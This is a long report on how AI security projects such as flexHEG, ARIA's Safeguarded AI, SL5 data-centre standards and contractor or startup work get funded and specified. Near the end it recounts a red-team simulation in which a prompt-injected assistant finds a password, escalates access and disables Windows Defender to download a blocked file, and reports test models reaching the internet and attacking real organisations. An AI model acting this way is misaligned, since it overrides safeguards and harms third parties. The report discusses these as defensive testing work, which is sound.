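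Longview, which advises donors, offered to help start an FRO to build flexHEG. It was looking for founders who had designed secure hardware in industry, and wanted working devices within two to three years. The first grant would be $2–10 million, which was also the total Longview expected to award through the entire call. The call also covered location checks, limits on how fast weights can leave a machine, attacks on existing chips, and workshops. Even the full $10 million would have been only a third of IFP's budget, so the founders would have needed to raise another $20 million while designing the device. The call closed in June 2025, and it is unclear whether it led to an FRO.

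Longview thought ordinary companies could be checked without the hardware, and that a hostile state willing to break the rules openly could probably defeat it. The devices would be most useful against a country that wanted to cheat but feared being caught, because even an imperfect enclosure might deter it if tampering was likely enough to be detected.

FlexHEG also depends heavily on companies outside the project. A non-profit can design a second processor but cannot fit it to the chips Nvidia sells. Longview therefore preferred designs that engineers could add to existing chips or install as a software update, and some groups now propose tapping a data centre's network cables instead of modifying the chips.

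Fast AI progress poses a different risk to this plan than to the Great Refactor, which is that the device could arrive too late. Better models could help engineers design it and find its weaknesses, but they will not make it unnecessary. IFP wanted the technology in data centres built over the next few years because it expected them to hold most future AI hardware. A three-year programme that began when Longview's call closed would finish in mid-2028, and chipmakers would still have to turn the prototype into a product. Chips sold before then would lack the device unless someone could add it later.

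### The British founder residency

In 2025, ARIA and Convergent Research also ran a six-month residency in which teams of founders turned an idea into a full plan and then presented it to funders. Under Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK*, each participant could receive £20,000 and had to commit 20 hours a week, so founders could keep their existing jobs while they tested the idea. They interviewed likely users, held a workshop for their field and trained with people who had run FROs.

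Teams were to plan for £10–14 million over three to five years. Those that wanted more had to show how they would raise the rest. All projects had to fit one of ARIA's chosen research areas and need a new organisation, or at least fall outside what ARIA's existing programmes would fund.

One of the five teams worked on hardware-enabled governance of AI, which uses chips themselves to check or enforce rules about their use. In April 2026, Convergent Research (2026) announced the two FROs that came out of the residency, both in other fields. Echo Labs measures and forecasts the condition of ecosystems, and Meridial is building a microscope to follow connections in living brains. Neither Convergent nor ARIA appears to have said what became of the hardware team.

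Failing to win funding here is weak evidence that a team's idea was unsound. Convergent had expected to fund only one or two FROs, so most teams were bound to go unfunded. A hardware project would also have had to compete for ARIA's £21 million of awards with an ecology project and a brain-imaging project, whose benefits are easier to explain to the public. Nobody outside the selection knows whether that mattered. The residency at least let founders find out cheaply whether anyone would back them. At £20,000 each, a team of three would have cost £60,000 plus travel, less than half of one per cent of the £14 million that Meridial received.

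### ARIA's £18 million organisation

ARIA's most ambitious attempt was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to obtain mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. The plan was to run, in a secure environment, powerful models that might be unsafe to release, and to let out only results that separate software had checked.

For example, AI assistants would help engineers write a mathematical model of an electricity grid and a list of safety rules, such as a maximum load for each line. A more powerful model, isolated from the outside world, would then design a controller and write a proof that it obeyed the rules. A small, trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. If the safety checks failed while the grid was running, a simpler backup controller would take over. The proof would be only as good as the model of the grid, so ARIA also wanted ways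 to represent uncertainty and to put a limit on the probability of an accident.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published in April, offered £1 million in total for up to five small teams to spend three and a half months planning an organisation that could do the machine-learning part of the programme. One non-profit would then receive £18 million to do the work in 2026 and 2027. ARIA warned that it might fund none of them.

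ARIA set unusually strict conditions in the full call it issued under the same title in June. The organisation had to be in Britain and have excellent cybersecurity. Its board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, which would bring the budget to £21.6 million, or £10.8 million a year. Meridial, by comparison, has £14 million for several years.

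ARIA did not let for-profit companies apply or universities host the work directly, because it did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. It was worried about misuse, since a system that can design a controller for a power grid might also help someone attack a grid. A leading AI company or a university could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit, and could share its brand, staff and money with it, but the non-profit needed its own board and legal structure.

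ARIA's application form allowed up to forty pages on the organisation, compared with up to ten on the technical plan. Applicants had to explain how they would make the non-profit's important features hard to change later and stop its inventions from passing to a company with other aims.

Applicants also had to predict how much of their expected progress would come from general improvements in AI, which proved to be the decisive issue. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, gives programme director David Dalrymple's account. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before the application deadline of 1 October, he told colleagues that he would probably choose no team, because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated effort. ARIA's chief technology officer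 asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA turned to the programme's open-source tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs, and broadened them to cover software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. He expected labs to use the tools to train their models, which would then become better at using the tools.

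The decision looks largely right a year later. Anthropic and Theorem's project shows that a general model can now write proofs about real software on a large scale, and ARIA would have spent two years and £18 million trying to develop related abilities. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the plan, because proving that a program will not crash is much easier than building a trustworthy mathematical model of a national grid.

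ARIA also gave up its plan for a public-interest board to control these capabilities, which better models do not replace. It had wanted such a board because it considered the capabilities dangerous in the wrong hands, and it had excluded for-profit companies for the same reason. If the capabilities arrive "by default", they arrive mostly inside for-profit companies. ARIA also needs someone else to maintain the programme's tools, which the new organisation was supposed to take over in 2027.

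### What fast AI progress leaves undone

A multi-year plan can remain worthwhile despite rapid AI progress if it funds something that better models will not soon provide, but this is hard to judge in advance. In 2025, translating C into Rust looked like the expensive part of the Great Refactor, and proving properties of the original C code looked even more expensive.

Cheaper work can also make a single lab willing to pay for a tool that its competitors would use too. In the earlier example, a $10 million tool would save each of six labs $3 million. If AI cuts the cost to $2 million, any one of them would gain $1 million by building it, even if its competitors then used it for free. A funder that had started a non-profit to build the tool would have wasted its money. Similar reasoning may explain why Anthropic paid to verify other people's libraries, although the company also gains from showing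 what its models can do.

The reply is that unprofitable infrastructure can stay unbuilt because better models do not give anyone a reason to build it. A lab that does not want inspectors to check its training runs will not install flexHEG just because designing it has become cheap. Somebody also has to manufacture the devices, try to break their security in a laboratory and persuade rival governments to trust them, and AI makes only some of that work cheaper.

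Open-source software provides some evidence for this. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But the company had already found in May that maintainers were a major bottleneck, because finding flaws had become easy compared with fixing them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Anthropic has since worked with a project of the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers deal with the reports. An FRO could do the same on a larger scale, without depending on one lab's interest.

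Proofs leave a similar gap, because someone has to decide what to prove. A program that never crashes could still accept any password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the claim, but the limits of Anthropic's own proofs support it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders pay for tools that fit into programmers' normal work and for tests of how well AI writes specifications. It also suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the results.

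This argument has limits too. Models may become good at writing specifications, or at preparing patches that maintainers can accept quickly. Building missing infrastructure also does not always require a new organisation. A fund that paid existing maintainers might get more flaws fixed than an FRO that spent its first year hiring.

A funder who still wants to start such a non-profit could ask, as ARIA does, for a forecast of what ordinary AI progress will deliver before the project ends. Suppose that $60 million of the Great Refactor's budget was for translating and checking code, and $40 million was for getting people to use it. If models could do nearly all of the translating and checking by the second year, the project would still be worth running, but for much less money. A donor who had paid for safer libraries in everyday use, rather than for 100 million translated lines that few people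 might install, could then let the team stop translating and hire people to work with maintainers.

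## Contract engineering firms that build to a specification

A donor who wants a device that limits how fast data can leave a data centre can pay a contract engineering firm to design or build it instead of founding a non-profit. The client and the firm agree on a specification, a written statement of what the firm must build and how they will test it. The firm assigns engineers it already employs, then moves them to other work after delivering the device. This is quicker than hiring a new team, and the client can stop after one project. But somebody has to know what to ask for, which is often the hardest part in AI security.

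### Who writes the specification

AI labs can copy less of a specification from established standards than clients in older industries can. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, treats frontier data centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold assets that capable states and sophisticated insiders want to steal. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. Two other documents from 2026 are closer to specifications that an engineer could build from.

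One such specification is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The SL5 Task Force, at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, issued version 0.1 in March. About 100 people take part in the technical work, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The group also plans to build prototypes of new security measures, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

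The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves", which are isolated systems that hold the model weights and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Some requirements are exact, but others omit a number or decision that a builder would need before starting.

| Part | What the draft fixes | What it leaves open |
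|---|---|---|
| Shielded racks for enclave computers | Must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz | Whether a lower figure would be enough |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each certified to a named US standard | Whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker |
| Data leaving an enclave | A physical limit on speed | The speed |
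| Position of an enclave | All in one facility | Whether it needs its own rack, room or building |
| AI chips | Must block the host computer from their memory and reject unsigned code | Whether such chips will be available in time |
| Staff with access | Two cleared people present at all times | Whether a private company can vet people well enough |

A firm could use this table to quote a price for the racks. A reduction of 100 decibels means that only one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets out, which an engineer can check with a transmitter inside the rack and a receiver outside. The table might still specify the wrong rack, since the task force is asking whether the full 100 decibels is necessary.

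The missing speed limit matters more. At one megabyte per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. Stretching that to a year would require a limit of about 63 kilobytes per second, or roughly 10,000 words of plain text, and a few hundred AI agents writing at once could use all of it. The task force suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. A contractor cannot choose for the lab between a stricter limit and more convenient research.

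The other document is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a strategy for SL5 facilities that run trained models. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, control the flow of data. The protocols for passing data between parts come with mathematical proofs. Each component has only the features it needs, because every extra feature gives an attacker something else to try.

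RAND believes such a facility can be built today with proven technologies. The SL5 task force is less confident about the hardware, pointing out that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor and that commercial chipmakers do not try to stop physical attacks. Part of the difference is probably that RAND's facility has fixed software, limited connections and very few visitors, so its chips face fewer kinds of attack. RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because these restrictions would be too severe for most users.

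The strategy defines the architecture and a method for turning a concept into a circuit. It recommends starting on the detailed design and the prototype, but leaves that work to whoever takes up the recommendation. At this stage, a contractor could reasonably quote a price for the design work but not for the whole facility.

A client with only a general aim can pay the contractor to turn it into a specification. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company in Sheffield, describes how it does this for AI in a job advert, *Field Specialist*. Its engineers list ways that AI could develop, then find a point in a bad scenario where someone could intervene. They turn that point into a claim about an AI system, turn the claim into an engineering problem and sketch how a solution would reach users. They write the specification and a work plan only after these steps. For the device that limits data,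 the bad scenario might be that a state steals a model, and the claim might be that no more than five gigabytes left the enclave today.

A contractor that writes its own specification may choose requirements it already knows how to meet. The client can reduce this risk by buying the specification as a separate job and letting other firms bid to build it. Standards committees have a milder version of the problem. The SL5 draft's acknowledgements include the heads of several companies that sell security technology. Their knowledge is valuable, but they may also gain if labs have to buy what the standard requires.

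### Fixed price or time and materials

Under a fixed-price contract, the firm quotes one price and pays for any overrun. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for each day worked and for parts, and therefore for any overrun.

Suppose a firm expects four engineers to finish a device in six months. At 110 working days each and £700 a day, the labour comes to £308,000. A careful firm that offers a fixed price adds perhaps 20 per cent for overruns and quotes about £370,000. If the job then takes 660 engineer-days instead of 440, the firm earns about £560 a day. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client would have paid £462,000.

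Fixed prices suit jobs such as the shielded rack, where the requirement is clear and engineers have built similar things before. They are a poor fit for research because nobody knows how many attempts it will take to make, for example, an enclosure that detects a very fine drill. A firm would have to quote a huge sum or risk bankruptcy. Charging for time and materials avoids this, but leaves the firm with little financial reason to finish.

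Many clients therefore split the work. They pay by the day, often up to a cap, for a design and a rough prototype, then ask for a fixed price once both sides know what they are building. For RAND's data centre, a client could pay for the detailed design first and decide whether to build after seeing it.

### Changing the specification midway

A client who wants to change the specification after work has started normally has to ask in writing. The firm then estimates the extra cost and delay, and both sides sign before the engineers change anything. For example, if a lab stops using the network card that its data limiter depends on, a contractor on a fixed price has to reopen the contract, while a focused research organisation (FRO) can change its plan the same day.

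A client that wants to change the specification partway through the job is in a weak position to bargain, because another firm would need months to understand the half-finished design. The contractor can charge more for the change than it could have at the start. Clients can limit this by agreeing on day rates for changes in advance, or by paying for the whole job by the day.

The SL5 task force expects to refine its draft standard considerably, so a contract has to name the version it requires. If it merely promises "compliance with the SL5 standard", that could mean something different by the time of delivery. Changing requirements are harder to accommodate in chips, because a chipmaker must design security features into the silicon before manufacturing begins. The task force advises labs to approach chipmakers while the architecture is still being designed.

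Contracts do cope well when AI progress makes a project unnecessary. Amodo's projects mostly last two to eight months, according to its advert *Entrepreneur in Residence*. If a client orders a translation tool and a general AI model overtakes it, the client loses one project's fee. By contrast, ARIA would have committed £18 million over two years to the non-profit it decided not to fund.

### The acceptance test

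The acceptance test determines whether the client must take the product and pay the rest of the fee. The SL5 draft tells labs to write acceptance criteria into their purchase contracts and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check whether a chip keeps the host computer out of its memory, produces a valid cryptographic proof of its identity and setup, and rejects unsigned code.

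Testing a sample of chips is a good way to find a design fault, which every chip shares, but a poor way to find sabotage that affects only a few. If an attacker altered ten chips out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about nine times out of ten. The task force also calls for physical inspection of critical parts and for protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

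An engineer can easily test a data limiter's speed by trying to push data through it faster than the limit and measuring what comes out. But the client wants to know whether a state could get around the device, and no acceptance test can reproduce a $1 billion state operation. The contract therefore has to replace that question with ones that engineers can answer in a few weeks.

The client also has to decide who judges the result. Under the SL5 draft, a lab's own security chief can certify that a facility meets the building requirements, whereas a government normally certifies the rooms that hold its secrets. The task force leaves open whether self-certification gives any real assurance. A security chief who has already told the board when the facility will open has a reason to certify it.

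### Who owns and maintains the result

In Britain, a firm that writes software or produces a design for a client normally keeps the copyright unless the contract transfers it. Clients who pay for a complete product usually ask for the transfer. The firm may keep the general tools it brought to the job, which it needs for other customers, and license them to the client.

Whether a contract can produce a public good depends on who owns the results. A lab may keep a tool it has paid for to itself, but a donor or government can make publication a condition of payment. The firm loses nothing by publication if its fee covers the work, although it may charge more for a design that competitors can copy. Secrecy is common when companies are paying. Amodo, for example, says on an older page that it can share little about its work because of its clients' intellectual property.

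The device also needs maintenance, which a firm that has been paid in full has no duty to provide after any warranty ends. Its engineers may be working on other projects by then. The client can pay a retainer to keep them available. Two days a month at £700 a day would cost £16,800 a year, which is cheap for a device that protects a frontier model but hard to fund once the grant has ended.

The SL5 draft advises labs that commission critical components to keep the source code, the build scripts that turn it into a working program, and the tests. With these, another firm can repair a flaw if the first has closed or raised its prices. Switching firms will still take time, because the draft also requires labs to screen outside developers and to have a cleared employee escort visiting suppliers wherever the protected systems are.

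### Amodo Design

Amodo was founded in 2023 and reports that it has doubled in size every year since. It runs dozens of projects at once, most with about four engineers. Amodo's *Electronics Engineer* lists MIT, Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College, ARIA and RAND among those that have used its services. Clients hire it to build a complete product, to provide extra engineers for a busy period, or to study whether an idea could work.

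Amodo chooses its projects partly by their social value. According to its *Mechanical Engineer*, it concentrates on AI safety, biosecurity, "humane tech" and tools for science, and looks for work that the market fails to reward. Because the market does not pay for such work, Amodo depends heavily on governments, universities and philanthropists. It can turn down projects it considers harmful but cannot make clients commission the ones it considers most important. Amodo's *AI Verification* describes its work with governments and labs, as well as some AI work it does on its own initiative, including prototypes for checking how data centres are used.

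ARIA is a public funder that uses such a firm. In October 2024 it chose Amodo as one of nine "Activation Partners", organisations that help ARIA's researchers put their ideas into practice. *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports that Amodo was supporting 32 ARIA-funded teams by February 2026. The teams need things such as robots, sensors for extreme environments and clinical test equipment. A small team might need an electronics engineer for ten weeks but be unable to hire one for so short a time, whereas Amodo can move the same engineer from team to team.

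Shah, a product manager at ARIA, gives a figure for one project. Amodo built specialised hardware for Sangtera, a team working on robot dexterity, and ARIA estimates that this sped up the team's research by 6 to 12 months. That is a large gain from what may have been a short job. But ARIA was assessing a partner it had selected, and nobody can observe how fast Sangtera would have gone with another supplier. Few of the 32 teams appear to work on AI security, so their experience is better evidence that shared engineers help researchers than that Amodo can build something that withstands attack by a state.

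Contract firms also learn which problems recur. Amodo's engineers see the same bottleneck at several clients, and the company has developed three scientific instruments and now wants to sell them. It hopes to turn other ideas into separate companies, and cites Cambridge Consultants, an older British contractor that it credits with 27 such spinouts. This could be useful for AI security, because a firm that has built similar devices for three labs knows what a common design would need, even if it cannot reveal any lab's details.

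### Security firms with AI clients

Established security firms mostly look for flaws in things that others have built. In 2023 Trail of Bits, a New York firm, reviewed the safetensors file format for three AI organisations, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. Safetensors stores model weights and replaces an older format that could run an attacker's code when someone opened a file. Trail of Bits found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code this way, but it found gaps in the format's definition and checks, which the developers fixed. Hugging Face published the report, so the review benefited everyone who used the format.

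Anthropic has bought a more routine service. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) notes that in April 2026 the company had professional security contractors validating every bug report from its work with the Mythos model. This job is close to ideal for a contractor because the client supplies a report, the contractor tries to reproduce the flaw, and another expert can repeat the check if anyone doubts the result.

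Other firms help labs decide what to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote a paper on confidential inference, which means running a model on hardware that isolates the user's data and the model weights during processing. The hardware can also prove cryptographically which program it is running. The paper sets out the requirements for such a system and the components needed to meet them. Labs also pay Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to test their models, which makes it less independent than a firm they pay to design a server.

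### Paying for research from client work

A contract firm can spend its surplus on research that no client has ordered. The following budget gives a rough estimate of that surplus for a firm with 20 engineers who each work 220 days a year.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Days available | 20 × 220 | 4,400 |
| Days billed to clients | 70% of 4,400 | 3,080 |
| Income | 3,080 × £700 | £2,156,000 |
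| Costs, including pay, rent and equipment | 20 × £95,000 | £1,900,000 |
| Left over | | £256,000 |

The firm's profit from a year's work by 20 people would pay for fewer than three more engineers to do its own research, before tax and without paying its owners anything. At that rate, the firm would need about 55 years to save the £14 million that ARIA gave the brain-imaging FRO Meridial. Engineers may also do some research on the 1,320 days the firm does not bill, but they need much of that time for training, holidays between projects and finding the next client.

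The surplus is fragile as well. Each percentage point of billed time brings in £30,800, so the firm loses money if it bills less than about 62 per cent of its time. A fixed-price job that overruns by 220 days takes up time the firm could have sold for £154,000, or 60 per cent of the surplus. Charging £800 a day instead of £700 would more than double the surplus to £564,000. Banks and oil companies may pay that rate more readily than universities, so a firm that wants to fund its own research has a reason to take less interesting clients.

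AE Studio, an American software and AI consultancy, has made contract engineering its business model. It has had no outside investors since it started in 2016, and it argues that nobody can therefore tell it to stop funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its client work includes pricing software for the Brazilian airline Azul. It has 160 staff, 25 of them in research, according to its job advert *Alignment Scientist Engineer*.

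AE Studio's research team also works rather like a contractor. An outside researcher with a promising idea talks to the engineers about once a week, and the engineers run the experiments, so the researcher does not have to hire or manage anyone. This suits people at frontier labs and universities who have more ideas than they have time to test, although it depends on the engineers understanding an idea well enough to work on it between conversations.

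Outside funders can supplement client profits. AE Studio founded a non-profit, the AI Alignment Foundation, which lists Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Amaranth Foundation among its funders. At the surplus per person in the illustrative budget, AE Studio's other 135 staff would generate a surplus of about £1.7 million a year, only enough for 18 researchers at £95,000 each. Its real rates and costs surely differ, but a consultancy that puts almost a sixth of its staff on research needs either unusually good margins or donors.

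AE Studio's founders can protect research from investors but not from a fall in revenue. If a client such as an airline cancels a project, the firm has to find new work for the engineers or cut something, and no client would object to cutting the research. A donor who wants a particular AI security tool should therefore pay for it directly instead of hoping that a contractor will build it with spare money.

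### When the test misses something

Suppose a firm has agreed to build the data limiter for £308,000. The acceptance test checks that data cannot pass through the main connection faster than the limit. It does not cover the small port used to update the device's software, which would cost the firm £30,000 to check thoroughly. If the firm skips that check, the device still passes and the firm keeps the £30,000, but the client may have a device whose limit can be bypassed through the port.

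Economists call a contract incomplete when the two sides cannot write down everything that matters. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) analyses this problem, with private prisons as its main example. A government can specify the number of beds and the quality of the food. It is much harder to specify how well guards judge when to use force, and a prison company can save money by hiring less experienced guards.

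In their model, a contractor can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality. Cost-cutting effort *e*, measured in pounds, saves *c(e)* and reduces the value of the result to the client by *b(e)*. Further cost-cutting benefits the two sides together until the next pound of effort saves only one pound more than the harm it does, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. But the contractor keeps the savings and does not bear the harm, so it cuts too far, continuing until *c′(e) = 1*.

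The firm also improves quality too little. If it invents a better seal for the device, it has to persuade the client to pay extra. In the model, the two split the gain equally, so the firm invests only while each extra pound it spends creates at least two pounds of value.

Employees, the alternative to a contractor, need their employer's permission to act on ideas for cutting costs or improving quality, and they receive only part of the benefit. They therefore put less effort into both, which makes them worse at finding savings but also less likely to make harmful ones. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for employees is stronger when cost-cutting can do serious harm that the contract does not cover, and weaker when quality improvements are important.

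A hidden weakness in a lab's security could let someone steal its most valuable model, which favours using employees, but AI security also needs new ideas, which favours contractors. Security is unusual because the client may never find out about a failure. A badly run prison eventually has an escape or a riot, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab may not notice the theft and may keep recommending the contractor.

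Bringing the work inside a lab may not solve this. The theory assumes an employer who cares about the hidden quality, but a lab manager with a launch date may also prefer not to spend £30,000 on an obscure port. Neither the manager nor the contractor has to compensate outsiders for harm from a stolen model. The lab's advantage is that its own engineers will still be there next year and can look at the port when they have time.

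The theory also assumes that contractors care only about money. Engineers at Amodo or AE Studio may do the extra check because they believe in the work, and many others would do it out of professional pride. These motives are a good reason to hire such people, but they are less useful as a basis for a contract, because a client cannot easily tell a conscientious firm from one that only claims to be.

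### Ways to protect the client

The most direct remedy is to have an independent team attack the device before the client accepts it. Suppose the client withholds £60,000 of the contractor's fee until the test is done, and the contractor loses that money if the team finds a serious flaw. If the team has a 60 per cent chance of finding the weak port, skipping the check saves the contractor £30,000 but costs it £36,000 on average, so doing the check becomes the better choice. The client should choose and pay the team, which might otherwise depend on the contractor for its next job. A bonus for each serious flaw gives the team a reason to keep looking.

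This works only for weaknesses that the attackers can find. Sella Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 report on model weights, therefore wants the US government to carry out the hardest tests. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The exercises would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords, and would include methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. The labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

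These exercises would be much closer to the attack that SL5 is meant to stop. They would also require a lab to let spy agencies break into its systems, and more people would learn about each secret method the agencies used. A foreign lab or customer might trust the result less because the CIA had had access to the systems. For most contractors' products, a good commercial team is the only realistic option.

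The prospect of repeat business is a cheaper way to discourage a contractor from cutting corners. If a contractor expects £200,000 in future profit from a client and would lose it all on being caught, then cutting corners to save £30,000 is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 15 per cent. ARIA's long arrangement with Amodo has this advantage, since a researcher who receives a poor instrument will notice and complain. If a client never discovers security flaws, the contractor doesn't risk losing future work by being careless. The client may also reward the wrong firm, because it can see who delivered on time but not who checked the port. Repeat business therefore works best together with attack tests, which raise the chance of discovery.

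A client can also avoid relying on one firm. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. If each device had a one in ten chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, both would have one only one time in a hundred. Devices from different suppliers could still fail together if they use the same chip or software library, so the client also has to check which components each device contains.

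A better contract can require the firm to hand over its test records and source code, or to prove that no sequence of inputs makes the device exceed its limit. A proof is a much stronger acceptance test than a week of measurements, but if it covers only the main connection, inputs through the update port could still make the device exceed its limit.

Using equipment before depending on it is another way to find what the specification missed. Nevo suggests that the Defense Department or the Energy Department fund small pilot data centres that run models but do not train them. Staff could test individual SL5 components there, resolve design problems and gain experience before anyone builds a full-scale facility, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. A contractor whose limiter went into a pilot could stay on at a day rate to fix the problems operators found. The client would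 pay more than for a device that passed one test and went straight into service, but the second contract would have a much better specification.

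## Venture-backed startups

A venture-backed startup sells shares to investors and can spend their money for years before it makes a profit, whereas a contract firm can spend only what its clients pay. The startup can therefore hire quickly, offer engineers a stake in the company, and build something that no client has ordered. In return, investors expect the company to grow very large or sell itself to a larger one, and many AI security problems don't have enough customers for either.

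### How investors get paid

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, and usually has about ten years to return it with a profit. Its managers buy shares in perhaps 20 or 30 young companies. Most of these return little or nothing, so the gains from a few have to cover the losses on the rest. Before investing, a manager therefore asks whether the company could grow large enough to noticeably raise the whole fund's return.

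Suppose a startup builds the data limiter and sells it to five frontier labs for $5 million a year each, bringing in $25 million a year. If buyers value such companies at eight times their annual revenue, the startup is worth $200 million, and an investor with 15 per cent of the shares gets $30 million. That is only a tenth of the $300 million that a $100 million fund needs if it aims to triple its money, even though the startup has already sold to every lab it had in mind.

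Suppose the same engineers build software that monitors AI agents and sell it to 5,000 ordinary companies for $50,000 a year each. Annual revenue is $250 million, the company is worth $2 billion, and the investor's 15 per cent is worth $300 million, the fund's entire target. An investor should prefer this product even if it is much less likely to succeed, because a 10 per cent chance of $300 million is worth $30 million on average, while a 50 per cent chance of $30 million is worth $15 million.

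The lab business could still be a good one. With 50 staff costing $300,000 each, it would make a profit of $10 million a year, and founders who owned all of it could run it for decades. A venture fund can't wait that long, and whoever buys its stake will pay far more for a company that is still growing. A startup that already supplies all five labs can grow only by charging them more or selling something else. If each lab paid $50 million a year, the company would reach the same $2 billion, but at that price a lab might decide to build the device itself.

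Investors seldom have to use their votes or board seats to change the product, because the need to raise another round puts more pressure on founders. A startup typically raises enough money for 18 months to two years. When it raises again, having five labs as customers is good evidence that the product works, but new investors will ask where the next $100 million of revenue will come from. Founders who expect that question start early on a product for ordinary companies.

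Raising a lot of money also makes a modest success less attractive. Investors normally hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff get anything. If a company has raised $80 million and sells for $60 million, the investors can take all of it.

### Irregular

Irregular is the best-known startup that began with the labs as customers. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, and Omer Nevo, a mathematician who had worked at Google, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023 as Pattern Labs. (Sella Nevo, the RAND author, is a different person.) Omer Nevo told the Israeli newspaper Globes that he and Lahav expected AI systems to become powerful and autonomous quickly, and thought somebody had to find out how such systems would behave (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026).

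In September 2025 Irregular announced it had raised $80 million in its first two rounds, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Irregular (2025) put its annual revenue only at "millions". The investors valued it at $450 million, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). At eight times revenue, that valuation implies annual revenue of about $56 million, so the investors were paying for growth they hoped for. For an investor who bought at that price to make ten times their money, Irregular would have to be worth $4.5 billion. At the same multiple, it would need annual revenue of about $560 million, or $112 million from each of five labs.

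Irregular mainly tests new models' hacking abilities before the labs release them. Like the UK AI Security Institute, it has the models attack simulated networks, with a goal such as stealing a database. A typical job takes 48 to 72 hours and involves thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. OpenAI cites the results in its system cards (documents describing the risks of new models) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Google DeepMind researchers have used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*.

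Lahav describes one simulation in Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast interview with his investors. An AI assistant had permission to read a company's files and summarise them. An attacker who had got into the company's chat system told the assistant to download a file no matter what, but Windows Defender, Microsoft's security software, blocked the download. The assistant searched the files it could read and found a password in one of them. It used the password to gain more and more access until it could turn Windows Defender off, and then downloaded the file. Lahav stresses that this was a simplified setting. The simulation is useful for defence because the engineers can rerun the attack with one protection added or removed and see whether the result changes.

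Some of Irregular's work is free for others to use. The company helped write RAND's report on model weights and published SOLVE, a method of scoring how difficult a hacking task is. The British government and Anthropic use SOLVE, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*. Irregular has also worked on standards for governments that want their own AI data centres, covering how to protect the buildings and run models inside them. A startup can justify giving away work like this when it helps win paying customers, though Irregular has less reason to give away its simulation platform.

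When the interviewer asked why Irregular did not sell to ordinary companies, Lahav called the labs a "temporal niche". They are the first to meet the problems that advanced models cause, so working with them shows Irregular what other users will need 6, 12 or 24 months later and lets it have products ready. Sequoia gives much the same reason for its investment, expecting the current work to protect businesses that adopt AI later. Under this plan, the labs are both customers and a source of research for a much larger business. Both markets could benefit for a long time, but the plan would run into difficulty if ordinary companies supplied 90 per cent of revenue and the labs needed something that no other customer wanted.

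#### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked real organisations. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. In one test it had also given its fictional target a name that matched a real website, and several models attacked that website. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It has since cut the models off from the internet entirely, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

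The mistake does not seem to have hurt the business. Nevo said in September that Irregular had lost no clients, was doing more work for the big labs and had grown to 50 employees. Later that month the company was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times the previous year's, from a group led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). The round was not yet final.

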